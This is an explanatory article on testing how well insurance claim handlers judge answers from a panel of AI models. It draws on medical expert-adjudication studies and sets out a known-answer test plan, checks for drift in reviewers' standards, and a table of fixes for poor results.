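Medical researchers have long used expert adjudication as a reference standard. In the eye-image study by Krause and colleagues, single specialists missed between 17.9% and 25.6% of the moderate or worse cases, while the majority vote missed 11.9%. Yet the majority vote and the agreed grades had a weighted kappa of 0.91 across all grades, so kappa can be very high even when the vote misses some of the cases that matter most.

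Better labels also made a real improvement easier to see. When the researchers gave their AI sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease, measured against the agreed grades, rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against the majority vote, the score barely changed.

In large drug trials, expert committees review the events that local doctors report, without knowing which treatment a patient received. Two experts judge each event separately, the committee discusses any disagreement, and its chair breaks ties. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed 87.9% to 99.2% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 61.6% to 88.0% of reported hospital stays for heart failure, whose symptoms overlap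 with those of other conditions.

Wandel and colleagues then compared the committee's decisions with what later happened to the patients. In one trial, 36.7% of patients whose hospital stay the committee had confirmed went on to die, compared with 36.4% of those whose stay it had rejected. In another, inadequate paperwork caused nearly 92% of rejections. Many of the rejected events may therefore have been real, although any hospital stay is associated with a higher risk of death in these patients. An insurer could similarly check its refusals against the outcomes of complaints, appeals and court cases.

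### A test plan

The insurer could start with, say, 200 factual claims whose answers it knows from records such as repair logs. Someone who hasn't seen the AI outputs should determine those answers.

| Panel's answer | Cases | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 80 | Whether the handler overrides good answers |
| Unanimous and wrong | 30 | Whether the handler resists a shared error |
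| Split, majority right | 60 | Whether a weak dissent misleads the handler |
| Split, majority wrong | 30 | Whether the handler recognises a good dissent |

In half of the 60 cases where the majority is wrong, a wrong output should be the best written. If too few of the panel's past errors are well written, the team can polish some. The team should mix the test cases into ordinary work without labeling them as tests.

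1. The handler records an answer before seeing the outputs. This shows how well the handler does alone, and it lets the team calculate RAIR and RSR.
2. The handler reads the outputs and makes a final decision.
3. A second handler decides 50 of the cases without seeing the first handler's decisions. The team adds 50 questions of interpretation and calculates kappa separately for each kind.
4. The team compares the final decisions with the handler's first answers, the best model alone and a simple majority vote. It should choose the best model using other cases, because the top scorer on this test may partly have been lucky.
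5. The team counts how often the handler overrode the majority, separately for right and wrong answers.

A single override rate can hide a large difference in quality. Suppose two handlers complete the test and each overrides 50 answers:

| | Handler 1 | Handler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong majority | 36 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Overrode a right majority | 14 of 140 | 35 of 140 |
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
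| Overrides that were right | 72% | 30% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 60% |

A simple vote would score 70%, so Handler 1 improves on the panel's result and Handler 2 makes it worse. Even Handler 1's result is uncertain, because catching 36 of 60 errors is compatible with a true catch rate from about 47% to 71%.

The test also contains more panel errors than normal work would, so its accuracy figures need adjusting. In the earlier example with shared answers, the majority was right in 80% of split cases and 88% of unanimous ones. If Handler 1 caught errors and overrode right answers at the same rates as in the test, accuracy would rise to 84% on split cases but fall to 86% on unanimous ones. Handler 1 would therefore improve on the majority vote only where the majority is right less than about 86% of the time. That threshold may be lower in practice, because people miss more errors when errors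 are rare.

Questions of interpretation need a different test. The team can include a few undisputed cases, such as a river flood, and count wrong answers on those. For the rest, it can check whether handlers apply the insurer's recorded interpretation consistently and cite the policy in their reasons. The team shouldn't count agreement with the panel as success.

### Drift and learning

Reviewers can change their standards without noticing. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, an analysis of a stroke trial, lists as a limitation that nobody gave adjudicators the same cases again to check whether their decisions would change. An insurer, for example, could put 20 old claims back into each handler's queue every three months, with names and dates changed. It should leave out any the handler recognises, as Dooskin did with familiar A/B tests.

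When a handler changes decisions on old claims, the changes probably reflect learning if the handler's accuracy also rises on new known-answer cases of similar difficulty. If accuracy doesn't improve, the handler's standard may be drifting. On a question of interpretation, the team should first check whether the insurer has amended the criterion, since a handler who follows new guidance should decide some old claims differently.

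Some references recommend at least 80% agreement between assessors, according to the same analysis. The two handlers with a kappa of 0.375 would meet that standard, so the team should also track kappa and the rarer answer.

The team should also repeat the known-answer test whenever it replaces a model, changes a prompt or redesigns the display. It should test experienced reviewers as well as new ones, because the benefit of an AI's help can fade with practice.

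### What to change after a poor result

| Result | Likely problem | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers disagree mainly on interpretation | Unclear criterion or too many categories | Write down one reading, or merge categories that make no practical difference |
| Handlers disagree on checkable facts | Missing records or hard calculations | Give everyone the same sources and a suitable tool |
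| One handler decides repeated cases differently | Drift or haste | Reduce the quota and show the reasons for earlier decisions |
| Handlers agree with one another but are wrong | Shared assumptions | Add a reviewer with different training, and give everyone feedback from known answers |
| Handlers accept unanimous wrong answers | Deference to the panel | Require a first judgment, and check more unanimous cases at random |
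| Handlers accept fluent wrong answers | Influence of style | Put the outputs in a common format with the evidence first |
| Handlers override many right answers | Too little trust in the panel | Show its track record, and require evidence for each override |
| The best model beats the handlers on facts | Review adds errors | Let that model decide routine factual cases, with random checks |

The team should make one change at a time and retest with new cases, since handlers may remember the answers to the old ones. If the best model takes over routine factual questions, the handler should still decide what the policy means.
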